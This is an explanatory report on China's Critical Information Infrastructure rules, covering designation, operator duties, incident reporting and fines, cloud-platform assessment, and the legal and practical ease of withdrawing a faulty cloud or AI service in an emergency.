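# China's Critical Information Infrastructure Rules and State Control over Cloud and AI Services

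## The law, the agencies and the question of withdrawal

The State Council, China's cabinet, brought the Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations into force on 1 September 2021. The regulations allow government departments to designate computer systems whose failure would gravely harm the country, and they impose duties on the operators. Hospitals, banks and ministries in China, as elsewhere, now do part of their work on cloud platforms and AI models from outside companies. If one of those services had to stop at once, would it be easier for China to stop it than for the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States?

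Withdrawing a cloud or AI service may be easier in China because the state directs its companies more closely than Western governments direct theirs. But "easier" could mean that officials face fewer legal hurdles, that the withdrawal does less damage, or that someone orders it sooner, and a state can do well on one of these counts and badly on another.

### What the Regulations protect

Article 2 of the Regulations defines critical information infrastructure (CII) as network facilities and information systems whose destruction, loss of function or data leakage may gravely harm national security, the economy, people's livelihood or the public interest. The Regulations are available in English as *Translation* (2021) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Article 2 also names the sectors where such systems are most likely to be found: public telecommunications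 and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services, e-government and the defence industry. A system in another sector can also count if the harm would be grave enough.

Suppose the financial regulator designates as CII the system a large bank uses to settle card payments for tens of millions of customers. The bank then becomes an operator, which is the organisation that runs a designated system and carries the legal duties for it. Designation applies to systems and not to whole companies, so the bank's recruitment website stays an ordinary website. The bank cannot decide for itself whether a system is CII, as 段, 蔡 and 汪 (2021), three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, pointed out in *《关键信息基础设施安全保护条例》速读* when the Regulations appeared. A cloud company does not become an operator merely by supplying the bank, though it may be one if a system of its own has been designated.

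### Which rules bind

Chinese rules are ranked, and a lower-ranking rule may not contradict a higher one. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text from China Daily, 2023) sets the order for laws, regulations and rules. A separate statute, the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (AppInChina, 2017), covers technical standards.

| Rank | Who issues it | Example | Does it bind companies? |
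|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | CII Regulations of 2021 | Yes, within the limits of the laws |
| Departmental rule | One ministry or several jointly | Rule on encryption in CII, 2025 | Yes, but it needs a basis higher up for any new duty |
| National standard | State Council or the standardisation authority | Draft standard on encryption in CII, 2026 | Only if it is a mandatory standard |

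The limit on departmental rules matters for withdrawal because a ministry cannot give itself a new power to shut down cloud services without a higher legal basis. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry's rule can add to companies' obligations or to the ministry's own powers only if it is based on a law, or on a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. A State Council decision would be enough, though, and the Council can make one without going to the legislature.

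When a matter falls to two or more departments, Article 92 lets them either ask the State Council for a regulation or write a joint rule. The State Cryptography Administration (国家密码管理局) took the second route with the encryption rule, *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定* (2025), which it issued together with the cyberspace and police authorities and which took effect on 1 August 2025. Departmental rules rank equally, and when two conflict, the State Council decides which applies.

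Companies must follow mandatory national standards and may not supply products or services that fall short of them, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. On 20 November 2026 the national committee for cybersecurity standards released a draft standard on encryption in CII for public comment. ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presented it as a step towards enforceable technical requirements. However, the draft is not binding, and once adopted it would bind companies by its own force only if it were a mandatory standard.

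The Standing Committee adopted the Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. A draft of the CII rules followed on 10 July 2017, available in English as DigiChina's *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations (Draft for Comment)* (2017). The final Regulations came into force only on 1 September 2021. The amended Cybersecurity Law has applied since 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes that the amendment renumbered articles, so the old Article 59 on fines is now Article 61. China still had no general AI law in May 2026, but the State Council planned to speed up work on one, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

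### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), established in 2014, coordinates the other agencies. Together they run the cybersecurity review, a national security examination that covers, among other things, the network products and services that operators buy.

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the police ministry, guides and supervises CII protection across the country. According to the law firm Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026), under new measures in force since 1 October 2026, police may make one routine on-site visit a year to a CII operator. At least two officers must come, with credentials and a written notice.

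The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and oversees CII protection within that remit.

Protection departments are the ministries and regulators responsible for individual sectors. Each designates the CII in its sector, supervises the operators and maintains a sector emergency plan.

This division of labour resulted from a long contest between agencies. The 2017 draft made the MPS one of several bodies with duties in their own fields, and the CAC was to write the designation guidelines jointly with the MPS and the telecommunications regulator. Under the final text, each protection department writes its own rules and files them with the MPS. Graham Webster and Paul Triolo anticipated this in their introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) of a set of MPS "guiding opinions", a policy document with no rank under the Legislation Law. They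 concluded that the MPS had gained significant ground and now had primary responsibility for CII protection, while the CAC kept the reviews of purchases. DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China’s Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) also described the arrangement as the product of a bureaucratic tug-of-war.

A first reason for caution about withdrawal is that a more state-directed system need not give one agency sole control over it. A cloud company that serves banks could have to deal with the financial regulator, MIIT, the police and the CAC over the same fault. That gives the state several ways to intervene, but it also gives each agency a reason to wait for another. The State Council has authority over all of them, since its regulations bind ministries and local governments, and it can settle disputes between departments. One cannot tell from the statutes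 how quickly it would do so in an emergency.

### Multi-level protection

CII duties do not stand alone. They rest on an older scheme, the multi-level protection system, which the police ministry was already running for about a decade when the Cybersecurity Law appeared. It sorts networks into five levels according to the harm that would follow from a successful attack. A translator's footnote in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the scale:

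- Level 1: harm to the rights and interests of individuals and organisations only.
- Level 2: severe harm to those interests, or some harm to social order and the public interest.
- Level 3: severe harm to social order and the public interest, or some harm to national security.
- Level 4: exceptionally severe harm to social order and the public interest, or severe harm to national security.
- Level 5: exceptionally severe harm to national security.

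A network's operator proposes its level and, from Level 2 upwards, files it with the police, who check the grading. From Level 3 upwards, an outside body must assess the network every year, and a new network must pass an assessment before it starts operating. Operators at every level must name people responsible for security, keep logs for at least six months and back up important data. CII operators must do all this and also meet the further duties in the Regulations.

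The filings give the police a record of which networks matter and how much, which would help anyone deciding which ones can safely be shut down. They do not give the police the power to shut a network down. Under Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law, operators that neglect these duties face correction orders, warnings and fines, but not closure. The purpose of the whole scheme is to keep systems running. Article 6 of the Regulations requires operators to ensure "secure and stable operation", and the definition of CII treats loss of function, which withdrawing a service would deliberately cause, as one of the harms to prevent.

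### Five ways to stop a service

Emergency withdrawal is the act of taking a cloud or AI service out of use quickly while people or institutions still depend on it. An outage is something else, because nobody decided on it. So is an orderly retirement, in which customers have months to move. Even within the definition, "stopping a service" covers acts of very different weight:

1. Closing a service to new users. An AI company stops taking registrations, and existing customers notice nothing. The Cybersecurity Law has no article on this in particular, although under Article 57 authorities dealing with an incident can require a network operator to take "necessary measures" to keep the harm from spreading.
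2. Disabling one function. The company turns off, say, a model's ability to run code or search the web, and leaves the rest working. Here too officials would have to rely on general wording.
3. Ordering customers to stop using a product. This order goes to the hospital or the bank, and the supplier may carry on serving everybody else. Article 67 provides for it where a CII operator uses a product that has not passed a required security review.
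4. Closing a provider. All its customers lose the service together, including those for whom it worked well. Under Article 69 the authorities can suspend a business, close its websites or applications, or revoke its licence, if it seriously fails to remove banned information.
5. Cutting a network. Everything that runs over the network fails with it. Under Article 60 the State Council may decide on or approve temporary limits on network communications in particular regions, to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major public emergency.

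The acts are listed by how widely each one reaches, which is not quite the same as how much harm it does. Telling every hospital in a province to stop using one diagnostic product could do more harm than closing a small provider.

Articles 67 and 69 are also penalties, so they apply only after a breach. An AI model can start giving dangerous answers even when its supplier has followed every rule. Article 60 does not require a breach, but it is the least targeted of the five and would be an odd remedy for one faulty model.

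### Power, ability and willingness

Suppose a model that analyses chest scans for several hundred hospitals, and runs on one company's cloud, has begun to miss tumours and nobody knows why.

*Power* is legal authority: whether some official has the right to order the hospitals, the developer or the cloud company to stop.

*Ability* is whether anyone can carry out the order and whether the hospitals can cope with the result. If the model runs only on the company's servers, its engineers can switch it off quickly. If it is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer, hospital machines may hold copies that the developer cannot reach. After a withdrawal, something else must read the scans, whether radiologists or a second model. This substitute is the fallback, and without one, stopping the model may have consequences that no hospital would accept.

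*Willingness* is whether the person who holds the power uses it, knowing that the stop will itself hurt some patients.

Any one of the three can easily exist without the others. A company can turn off its own service even if no official can order it to, and a regulator can have sweeping power over a service that has no fallback. An argument that China has broad powers to stop services therefore supports only one of the three parts of the claim that withdrawal is easier there.

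State direction is usually contrasted with a supervisory regime, in which firms run critical services and a regulator inspects, advises and sanctions them under statute. On paper, the Chinese arrangement looks much the same. Article 4 of the Regulations gives operators primary responsibility, and the protection departments inspect, guide and ultimately fine them. If state direction makes a difference, much of it must come from outside the Regulations. In August 2021, DigiChina's analysts judged China's approach much more proactive than that of the United States or the European Union, neither of which then had rigorous continuing evaluation of critical operators. That comparison is five years old and concerns inspection. Frequent inspection may give a regulator a better understanding of what depends on a service, which would help it manage a withdrawal. The regulator may still be unable to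 replace the service or unwilling to stop it.

Chinese operators have some duties that are relevant to their ability to withdraw a system. Article 36 of the Cybersecurity Law requires them to keep disaster recovery backups of important systems and databases, and to write and rehearse emergency plans. These duties are meant for attacks and breakdowns. A backup restores the same system, so it is of little use when the system itself is the danger.

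The Regulations give officials reasons both to order a service withdrawn and to hold back. Article 44 punishes officials for neglecting their duties and for abusing their powers, so an official takes a personal risk either by leaving a dangerous service running or by stopping a harmless one. Article 47 requires investigators to examine the departments' liability as well as the operator's after a major incident. Article 18 lists the complete stoppage of a CII system first among the "especially grave" incidents that a protection department must report to the CAC and the MPS, so an official who ordered a designated system shut down would be deliberately causing the outcome that the department exists to prevent.

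## How a system is designated and what its operator must do

An operator's duties begin when its protection department notifies it that its system has been designated as critical. Articles 8 to 11 of the Regulations set out the steps leading to that notice, and Articles 12 to 21 set out what the operator must then do. The Regulations do not expressly order the withdrawal of a system or expressly empower any official to order it. They still affect withdrawal because they determine who knows that a system is critical and what an operator risks by switching it off.

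### From sector rules to a notice

In DigiChina's English text of the *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021), Article 8 assigns protection departments to the sectors "mentioned in Article 2". A system outside those sectors can also be CII, and it is not obvious which department would designate it.

The departments file their designation rules with the MPS, but filing is not approval, and the Regulations give the MPS no express veto. Under Article 9 a department writing its rules must mainly consider three factors:

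- how important the system is to the core business of the sector;
- how much harm could follow if someone destroyed the system, if it stopped working or if its data leaked;
- how far the effects would reach into other sectors.

The Regulations attach no weights or thresholds to these factors. A port cannot work without its cargo-handling system, for example, which counts under the first factor, but a failure does less harm if a neighbouring port can take the ships. If the port is the only one that unloads gas for the region's power stations, the effect on other sectors may determine whether the system is designated. Anyone who wanted to withdraw the system would have to consider much the same questions, so a department that has designated carefully already has some of the information needed for an emergency decision.

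Article 10 requires the department to designate the systems, notify the operators promptly and inform the MPS. If a system later undergoes a relatively large change that may affect its designation, Article 11 requires the operator to report it. The department must decide again within three months of receiving the report, and it notifies the operator and the MPS. The Regulations do not define a relatively large change. Perkins Coie's *China Releases New Regulations on the Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure*, a 2021 law firm note, gives new machine rooms and new systems as examples.

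The procedure is older than the Regulations. The MPS's guiding opinions of July 2020, available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020), called on departments to write rules, designate systems, notify operators and adjust their lists as systems changed. According to Perkins Coie, the authorities had been notifying operators this way for some years.

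### Railways, roads and ports

Two published sets of transport rules show how departments have applied the Regulations. The Ministry of Transport issued the railway measures, *铁路关键信息基础设施安全保护管理办法* (2023), which took effect on 1 February 2024. They make the National Railway Administration the protection department. It sends its decisions to the operator and the MPS, and also sends the CAC a copy, a step the Regulations do not require. The measures list rebuilding a system, expanding it, and transferring it to a new operator as examples of a large change.

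The transport ministry itself designates highway and waterway systems under *公路水路关键信息基础设施安全保护管理办法*, in force since 1 June 2023. Provincial transport departments screen the systems in their provinces and send the ministry a preliminary opinion. The ministry then decides which systems to designate and keeps a list of them. It supervises those that operate nationwide and any others it chooses, and leaves the rest to the provinces. The ministry therefore designates provincial toll systems that provincial offices know better, and the two would have to coordinate in an emergency.

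Unlike the Regulations, the highway measures also take into account whether a system stores or processes "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. Both sets of measures require designated systems to meet at least Level 3 of the multi-level protection scheme. Neither set gives thresholds for designation. They repeat the three factors almost word for word and leave the criteria to separate designation rules, so a port company could not tell from the published text whether its system qualifies.

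These measures also apply the designation to systems rather than to whole organisations. A railway operator must name a person responsible for the security of each designated system. But some duties fall on the whole organisation, and officials have not always distinguished between a system and the organisation that runs it. In 2021, for example, the government opened a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi under rules that then applied only to CII. DigiChina wrote that this implicitly declared DiDi a CII operator.

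### Secrecy and the lack of an appeal

Neither the Regulations nor the transport measures require anyone to publish a list of CII. Article 30 of the Regulations bars officials from disclosing what they learn in CII protection work, and Article 46 provides for punishing those who do. Article 30 does not mention lists, but its wording would most naturally cover them. DigiChina had described who would be designated as one of the most consequential questions in Chinese technology policy, but under the Regulations only organisations that receive a notice learn the answer, and only for themselves.

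Secrecy has a good reason, since attackers could use a public list to choose targets, but it causes difficulty when a supplier wants to withdraw a service. Suppose an AI company discovers a dangerous fault in a model and considers shutting it down for all its customers at once. It cannot look up which of them use the model in a designated system. It may guess from its contracts, because Article 20 requires operators to sign security and confidentiality agreements with suppliers, but the Regulations do not require an operator to tell a supplier which systems are CII. The MPS receives every designation result and could help if the company asked and if the ministry also knew which systems contained the model.

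The Regulations give an operator no hearing before designation and no appeal after it. Chinese companies can challenge some official decisions under general statutes on administrative reconsideration and litigation, but the articles on designation do not refer to them. The only way to have a designation removed under the Regulations is through Article 11. An operator that has changed its system substantially can report the change, and the department may then drop the designation. This is not an appeal, because it depends on whether the system has changed, not on whether the original decision was wrong, and the same department decides.

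### The duties

Article 13 gives the head of the organisation overall responsibility and requires them to lead the handling of major incidents, which at least identifies who would decide on a shutdown. Article 14 requires the operator to set up a dedicated security body and run background checks on its head and key staff, with help from the police and state security. Members of that body must take part in decisions on cybersecurity and information technology. In 2021 DigiChina contrasted this with the United States, which relied on a voluntary framework that did not prescribe who took part in such decisions. Vetted staff should help an operator act quickly after an intrusion. They may not be able to tell that a medical or engineering model has begun to give bad advice, because their role under the Regulations is to protect the system, not to judge its output.

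The security body writes the emergency plan, holds regular drills and manages the security of outside services. Article 12 requires the operator to plan, build and start using its security measures at the same time as the system itself. The operator must test the system and assess its risks at least once a year, either itself or through an outside firm, and fix any problems found. The 2025 encryption rule from the State Cryptography Administration (国家密码管理局) also requires each protection department to report on its sector by 31 March each year.

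Under Article 19, operators must give priority to "secure and reliable" products and services when making purchases. A purchase that may affect national security must go through a cybersecurity review. *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (Creemers and Webster, 2022) presents the current review rules, which replaced a 2020 version on 15 February 2022. The 2020 version required operators to obtain a promise from the supplier not to interrupt supply or necessary technical support without good reason. A dangerous fault would presumably be a good reason, but the requirement shows that the drafters saw a supplier's withdrawal mainly as a threat.

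Under Article 21, an operator that merges, splits or dissolves must report this promptly and deal with the CII as the protection department requires. This is the closest the Regulations come to giving a department control over what happens to a system. A department could presumably tell a failing company to hand its system to another operator or retire it. But the power applies only when an operator merges, splits or dissolves, so a department cannot use it against a dangerous system run by a stable company.

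None of these duties requires an operator to keep a fallback for a supplier's service, but some sectors have stricter rules. Banks and insurers must have exit strategies and contingency arrangements for the information technology they outsource, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners. A bank that has prepared these properly would cope much better with suddenly losing a cloud service than an operator that has met only the general duties.

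### One hour to report

Article 18 requires operators to report major incidents, and major threats they discover, to the protection department and the police. The CAC's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (China Law Library), in force since 1 November 2025, give CII operators one hour to report and most other network operators four. For the more serious incidents, the authority that receives the report then has half an hour to inform the national cyberspace and police authorities.

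The threshold for reporting an incident is low. According to Chambers, a ten-minute outage of the whole system or a thirty-minute disruption of its main functions will typically count as "relatively severe", the lowest level that operators must report. Some financial regulators require more frequent reports. During the two most serious kinds of incident, securities firms must give updates at least every thirty minutes until normal operation resumes.

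These deadlines help somewhat with withdrawal because officials learn of trouble early, possibly in time to stop a faulty service before it does more damage. However, the thresholds measure interruption, so a model that runs smoothly but gives wrong answers does not trigger them, and somebody would have to notice the harm in another way.

### A regime built for continuity

Article 35 of the Cybersecurity Law requires that CII be built to perform well enough to support "stable and continuous operations". This duty covers how the operator builds the system and does not forbid the operator from switching it off. But the law's definition of cybersecurity also emphasizes continuity. In CSET's translation, Article 76 defines cybersecurity as the capability to keep networks running in a stable and reliable manner, so a network shut down for safety reasons would not clearly meet the definition.

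The 2025 amendment changed the fines. Under both the original and amended law, the authorities first order a correction and issue a warning, but the amended law also lets them impose a fine of RMB 50,000 to 100,000 at that stage. The larger fines are as follows.

| Provision | What triggers the fine | Fine on the operator (RMB) | Fine on responsible individuals (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations, Articles 39 and 40 | Refusing to correct a breach, or a breach that harms cybersecurity | 100,000 to 1 million | 10,000 to 100,000 |
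| Regulations, Article 41 | Buying without a required security review | 1 to 10 times the purchase price | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Regulations, Article 42 | Persisting in refusal to cooperate with inspections | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | Refusing to correct a breach, or a breach that harms cybersecurity | 100,000 to 1 million | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | A breach with severe consequences, such as CII losing some of its functions | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
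| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | A breach with exceptionally severe consequences, such as CII losing its main functions | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

The maximum fine has risen from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million (about 1.5 million US dollars), except for unreviewed purchases, where the fine depends on the price. RMB 10 million is not much for a national bank or a grid company. The personal fine has also risen tenfold and probably matters more to the manager who has to decide. The only consequence listed in the top penalty band is the loss of main functions. Article 61 has no matching example for an operator that leaves a harmful system running, although the list is not exhaustive and the band below includes large data leaks.

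One case suggests that regulators consider a company's preparation as well as the outage itself. In 2024 a disruption hit WIND, a widely used financial data terminal. According to Chambers, the securities regulator faulted the vendor for inadequate monitoring, a poor backup and recovery plan and weak network management, and sent it a cautionary letter. The case involved a supplier and an accidental disruption, so it is only a rough guide to how officials would treat an operator that deliberately stopped its own system.

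### Switching off as a precaution

Article 61 punishes only breaches of duties on construction, staffing, backups, plans, supplier agreements and yearly tests, and it raises the fine if a breach leads to a loss of functions. An operator that has met all of these duties should owe nothing under this article if it then turns off its system for a good reason, such as a fear that the system has become dangerous, even if no one has yet been harmed. Article 27 also requires network operators to activate their emergency plans and take remedial measures as soon as an incident occurs, and switching off the system can be such a measure.

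Few operators will have a perfect compliance record, and a shutdown gives inspectors a reason to look for gaps. If they find that the operator never rehearsed its emergency plan, they can argue that this failure turned a brief precautionary shutdown into a loss of main functions, which makes the highest fines possible.

The shutdown may also count as an incident under the CAC's reporting measures. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025) summarises an incident as an event that harms networks, systems or data and has negative effects on the country, society or the economy, with possible causes including human factors and software defects. A deliberate stop that leaves a province without a payment system could fit this definition. The operator would be wise to report it within the hour, even if its lawyers doubt that the definition applies.

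Reporting an incident may reduce an operator's penalty, but the operator cannot rely on this when deciding what to do. Under section 11 of the measures, in the version from China Law Library, an operator that took appropriate steps to prevent, report and handle an incident "may be eligible" for a reduced penalty or none. Article 73 of the Cybersecurity Law likewise refers to the general rules on leniency in administrative penalties. Officials apply these provisions afterwards, and section 11 leaves them to judge whether the steps were appropriate.

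A well-prepared operator that stops one function, reports at once and keeps the rest running faces little risk. An operator that shuts down a whole designated system on a suspicion, with no fallback, takes a significant risk even if the suspicion was reasonable. The safest course is to report the suspicion as a major threat under Article 18 before shutting the system down, and wait for the protection department to respond. This delays the shutdown, and how long depends on how willing officials are to act.

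### An example: AI forecasting in a power dispatch system

A hypothetical provincial grid company uses a dispatch system to balance electricity supply and demand. The company wants to add an AI tool that forecasts the next day's demand and the output of wind and solar farms.

The National Energy Administration is the protection department under its 2022 cybersecurity measures for the power industry (*电力行业网络安全管理办法*). The three factors all support designating the dispatch system, because dispatch is core business, a failure could black out the province, and hospitals, railways and telephone networks all need electricity. The administration designates the system, notifies the company and informs the MPS. The designation does not cover the company's office email.

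Before buying the tool, the company must assess how the tool might affect the dispatch system, power production and national security, and write a report. If the tool may affect national security, the purchase must undergo a cybersecurity review. The company also signs the agreement on technical support and confidentiality with the supplier. A second set of rules, *电力监控系统安全防护规定* (2024) from the National Development and Reform Commission, requires contract terms in which the supplier guarantees that the product has no malicious programs or known flaws and accepts responsibility for it throughout its life.

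The same rules determine where the tool may run. They divide power control systems into four zones. Zone I holds software that monitors and controls equipment in real time, and Zone II holds software that works closely with it and strongly affects supply. Software for operational command and analysis belongs in Zone III or higher, and everything else can go in Zone IV. The tool would fit in Zone III if human dispatchers read its forecast and could ignore it. If the forecast fed straight into automatic scheduling, the tool would probably have to move up to Zone II. Zones I and II use a dedicated network that is physically separate from public ones, so a model on an outside company's public cloud could not directly control equipment there.

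The company's own cybersecurity department and the responsible dispatch centre, presumably the one a level above, must approve its security plan. An outside firm must test the tool before it goes live. The company must also decide whether the tool is a large change under Article 11. The dispatch system was already critical and will remain so, so the tool may well not affect the designation. A cautious company would report it anyway, because it can be fined for failing to report a change that counts. The energy administration would then have three months to decide again whether the system is critical, and the Regulations do not state whether the company may use the tool in the meantime.

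Once the tool is running, a member of the company's leadership serves as chief cybersecurity officer, and another named person is responsible for the dispatch system. Staff keep watch around the clock. The company tests the system and rehearses its emergency plan every year, spends at least 5% of its information technology budget on cybersecurity, and sends the energy administration a summary by 1 November.

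Then, in a cold spell, the tool starts to underestimate evening demand. If the dispatchers have kept their old forecasting method, they turn the tool off and return to that method. Dispatch continues and the company loses none of its main functions, so the outage thresholds do not apply. The law makes this withdrawal quite easy because the company kept a fallback and put the tool where it could be removed.

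If the company had instead let automatic scheduling depend on the tool and kept no other method, turning the tool off would disrupt dispatch. After thirty minutes of disruption, the company would probably have a reportable incident and would have to notify the energy administration and the police within an hour of learning of it. If inspectors found that the company had skipped its yearly drill and that this caused the loss of main functions, the fine could reach RMB 10 million. The manager on duty would therefore have a strong reason to leave the tool running for one more evening and correct its bad forecast by hand.

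The Regulations do not expressly give the energy administration power to order the tool's removal. The power industry's own rules give a narrower power to the dispatch centre that supervises the system. If the centre finds a major security risk that could cause a cybersecurity incident, it may disconnect the system from the data network or the power equipment. This power would apply more clearly to a hacked tool than to one that only forecasts badly.

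## Whether cloud providers are covered

The definition of critical information infrastructure (CII) in the 2021 Regulations does not mention cloud computing, so whether the rules cover a cloud platform depends on the definition's general wording and on who the platform's customers are. A single platform can host the systems of many CII operators, along with those of thousands of ordinary customers, and all of them lose service if it stops.

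### From the 2017 draft to the final text

Article 18 of the 2017 draft named cloud providers among the organisations whose systems would count as CII if their failure could gravely harm the country. In DigiChina's translation, it grouped telecommunications and broadcasting networks with organisations "providing cloud computing, big data and other such large-scale public information network services". DigiChina's *China’s Ambitious Rules to Secure ‘Critical Information Infrastructure’* (2017) concluded that Alibaba, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com were likely to fall under the rules, for example as cloud and big data providers. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *CII, Core Cybersecurity Law System Issued*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, also read the draft as extending CII to cloud infrastructure, and advised companies in the listed sectors to start checking their own systems.

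The final text dropped cloud companies from the list, along with healthcare, education, environmental protection, food, drugs and the news media. The list now covers the seven sectors already named in the Cybersecurity Law, the defence industry, and, through an open-ended clause, other systems whose failure would do grave harm. The drafters seem to have returned to the law's short list rather than decided to exclude cloud companies. The omissions therefore do not show that a cloud platform or a hospital's system can no longer be CII.

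The change does make a cloud company's position less certain. Under the draft, it belonged to a listed class, although its systems still had to meet the grave-harm test. To be covered now, it must fall under "public telecommunications and information services" or the open-ended clause. The telecommunications heading fits fairly well, because companies need a telecoms licence to rent out computing infrastructure in China, as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, notes in its *云计算产业发展研究报告* (2026). MIIT would therefore be the obvious protection department for a general-purpose cloud. A platform built only for government offices might fall under e-government instead, and one built for banks under finance. The Regulations do not settle which department should act when a platform serves all of these customers.

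The MPS had taken a clearer position before the final text appeared. In its 2020 guiding opinions, it told protection departments to list "cloud platforms" (DigiChina's translation) that meet the conditions for designation, alongside big data platforms and industrial control systems. The opinions are not binding, and the test of grave harm still applies. But a department that left out a very large cloud would be ignoring the published advice of the ministry with which it files its rules.

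A protection department may therefore designate a cloud platform, but no rule obliges it to designate cloud platforms as a class.

### Direct and indirect coverage

Suppose the bank from the earlier example runs its card payment system on a commercial cloud. The state can reach the cloud company in two ways.

A cloud provider is covered directly when a protection department designates its platform as critical information infrastructure. The company then becomes an operator, subject to the duties and fines that apply to operators. The department could designate the platform that serves banks without designating the company's other data centres.

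In the indirect route, the department designates only the bank's payment system, and the cloud company is a supplier. The bank's purchase may need a cybersecurity review, the procedure that the American chipmaker Micron failed in 2023. The bank must also monitor whether the cloud company keeps to their agreement on support and confidentiality. If the bank skips the review or the agreement, Articles 39 and 41 in DigiChina's text of the Regulations provide for fines on the bank and its managers, but not on the cloud company, which is bound mostly by its contract.

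The 2017 draft would have regulated suppliers more strictly. Tang and colleagues read its Article 35 as saying that companies providing cloud computing or outsourced information technology to CII must meet specific requirements, which the CAC would write with other departments. The final Regulations have no such article and leave most of the responsibility to the operator, which must get what it needs from the supplier by agreement.

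A customer's purchasing terms can require a cloud company to work with the CII rules even if no department has designated its platform. When the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics sought a year of government cloud service for 2026, it listed the CII Regulations and the state's 2019 rules on assessing cloud services among the policies to follow. It also asked for round-the-clock support, with staff on duty over public holidays and at other important periods. Chambers' *Cloud Computing 2025* (2025) states that clouds serving government bodies or CII operators must use encryption technology that the Chinese government recognises. Cloud services hosted in China also come under the multi-level protection scheme, whoever their customers are.

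How an emergency withdrawal would work depends partly on whether the cloud platform itself is designated as CII or only its customers' systems are. If MIIT has designated the platform, it already supervises the company and should know who is responsible for security there. If only the customers' systems are CII, the financial regulator can instruct a bank and the transport ministry can instruct a port, but each sees only its own part of what runs on the platform. The bank can stop using the cloud without anyone else's consent, but it cannot make the cloud company stop serving other customers, even if the fault it has found threatens them too.

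No public evidence shows that a protection department has designated any named cloud platform as CII. The departments don't have to publish their designations, so the lack of a public record is little evidence either way. At least one of the largest clouds is probably CII, given how many sectors use them, but this is a guess.

### The assessment of cloud platforms

On 24 December 2024 the CAC published a register of cloud platforms that had passed a national security assessment, and on 12 March 2025 it updated it. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration updated register of cloud platforms that passed computing service security* names Tencent Cloud and China Mobile Sichuan among the platforms included. Being on the register shows that the government has checked a platform with official and CII customers in mind, but not that the platform itself is CII.

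The assessment is based on the Cloud Computing Service Security Assessment Measures, which took effect on 1 September 2019. The CAC issued them jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), MIIT and the finance ministry, according to the Chinese text of the announcement. They cover cloud services that Party bodies, government bodies and CII operators buy. They define "cloud platform" as the software, hardware and facilities of a service and the systems for managing it.

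Under Article 5, a provider "may apply" for assessment (DigiChina's translation), and Article 2 describes the results as a reference for buyers. The measures themselves do not forbid a CII operator from buying from a platform that has not passed. The Beijing tender suggests that the pressure to apply comes from customers who ask for the assessment.

A company that runs several platforms must apply separately for each, according to the CAC's official answers on the measures (2019). The assessment then proceeds as follows:

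1. The provider sends its application to an office inside the CAC. It includes a security plan, a report on business continuity and supply chain security, and an analysis of how customers could move their data elsewhere.
2. Specialist technical organisations, which the office selects, test the platform against national standards and write a report.
3. A group of experts reviews the report and the application, and recommends whether the platform should pass.
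4. The four issuing departments consider the recommendation together.
5. The CAC gives final approval, and the office publishes the result.

The MPS guides CII protection but is not one of the four departments. If a platform passed this assessment and was also CII, its operator would answer to the CAC's office for the approval, and to the platform's protection department and the police for its CII duties.

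Approval lasts three years. A provider renewing its approval must apply at least six months before the approval expires, and a change in who controls the company requires a new assessment. In May 2023, for example, China Telecom's cloud business announced that the provincial government cloud it had built in Anhui had passed at the "enhanced" level. That approval would have run out around May 2026 unless the provider renewed it.

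Article 3 of the measures lists what assessors should emphasise, and two of its criteria are relevant to withdrawal. The first is "the feasibility and convenience of customer data portability", or how easily customers can move their data to another provider. The second is the provider's business continuity, which makes customers less likely to need to move. A platform could score well on continuity and still leave its customers stranded if the state ordered it to close.

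A customer changing cloud providers also needs more than portable data. A hospital that has copied its patient records to another cloud still has to get its software running there, connect it to its scanners and laboratories, and check that it works. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Guide for Application and Data Migration between Cloud Platforms* (2019), in force since March 2020, covers both applications and data. It is a recommended national standard (GB/T), so it does not oblige a provider to make migration possible.

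### Six months' notice

The measures' one rule on ending a service, Article 14, requires the provider of an assessed platform to tell its customers and the CAC's office at least six months before the platform stops providing services, and to help the customers migrate. This helps protect customers if a provider closes an unprofitable business. The six-month period is also the best published indication of how long the drafters thought an official customer might need to move.

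Article 14 makes no exception for emergencies. If a provider discovered that its platform was showing one customer's files to another, it could not wait six months to stop the service. Its lawyers could argue that the article concerns permanent closure, not a temporary stop, and that the general duty to respond to incidents takes priority. They would probably be right, but the measures do not settle the point, and the provider would have to decide before anyone could give it a firm answer.

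The CAC can also revoke an approval if a platform no longer meets the requirements, but the four departments must review the case first. The office learns of problems through spot checks and reports, and is supposed to focus on emergency response and major changes. However, the measures do not require a platform that loses its approval to shut down, or its existing customers to leave. Revocation would damage future sales to official buyers and might lead current ones to switch providers when their contracts end. It would therefore be a slow and uncertain way to stop a dangerous service.

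### What the cloud standards add

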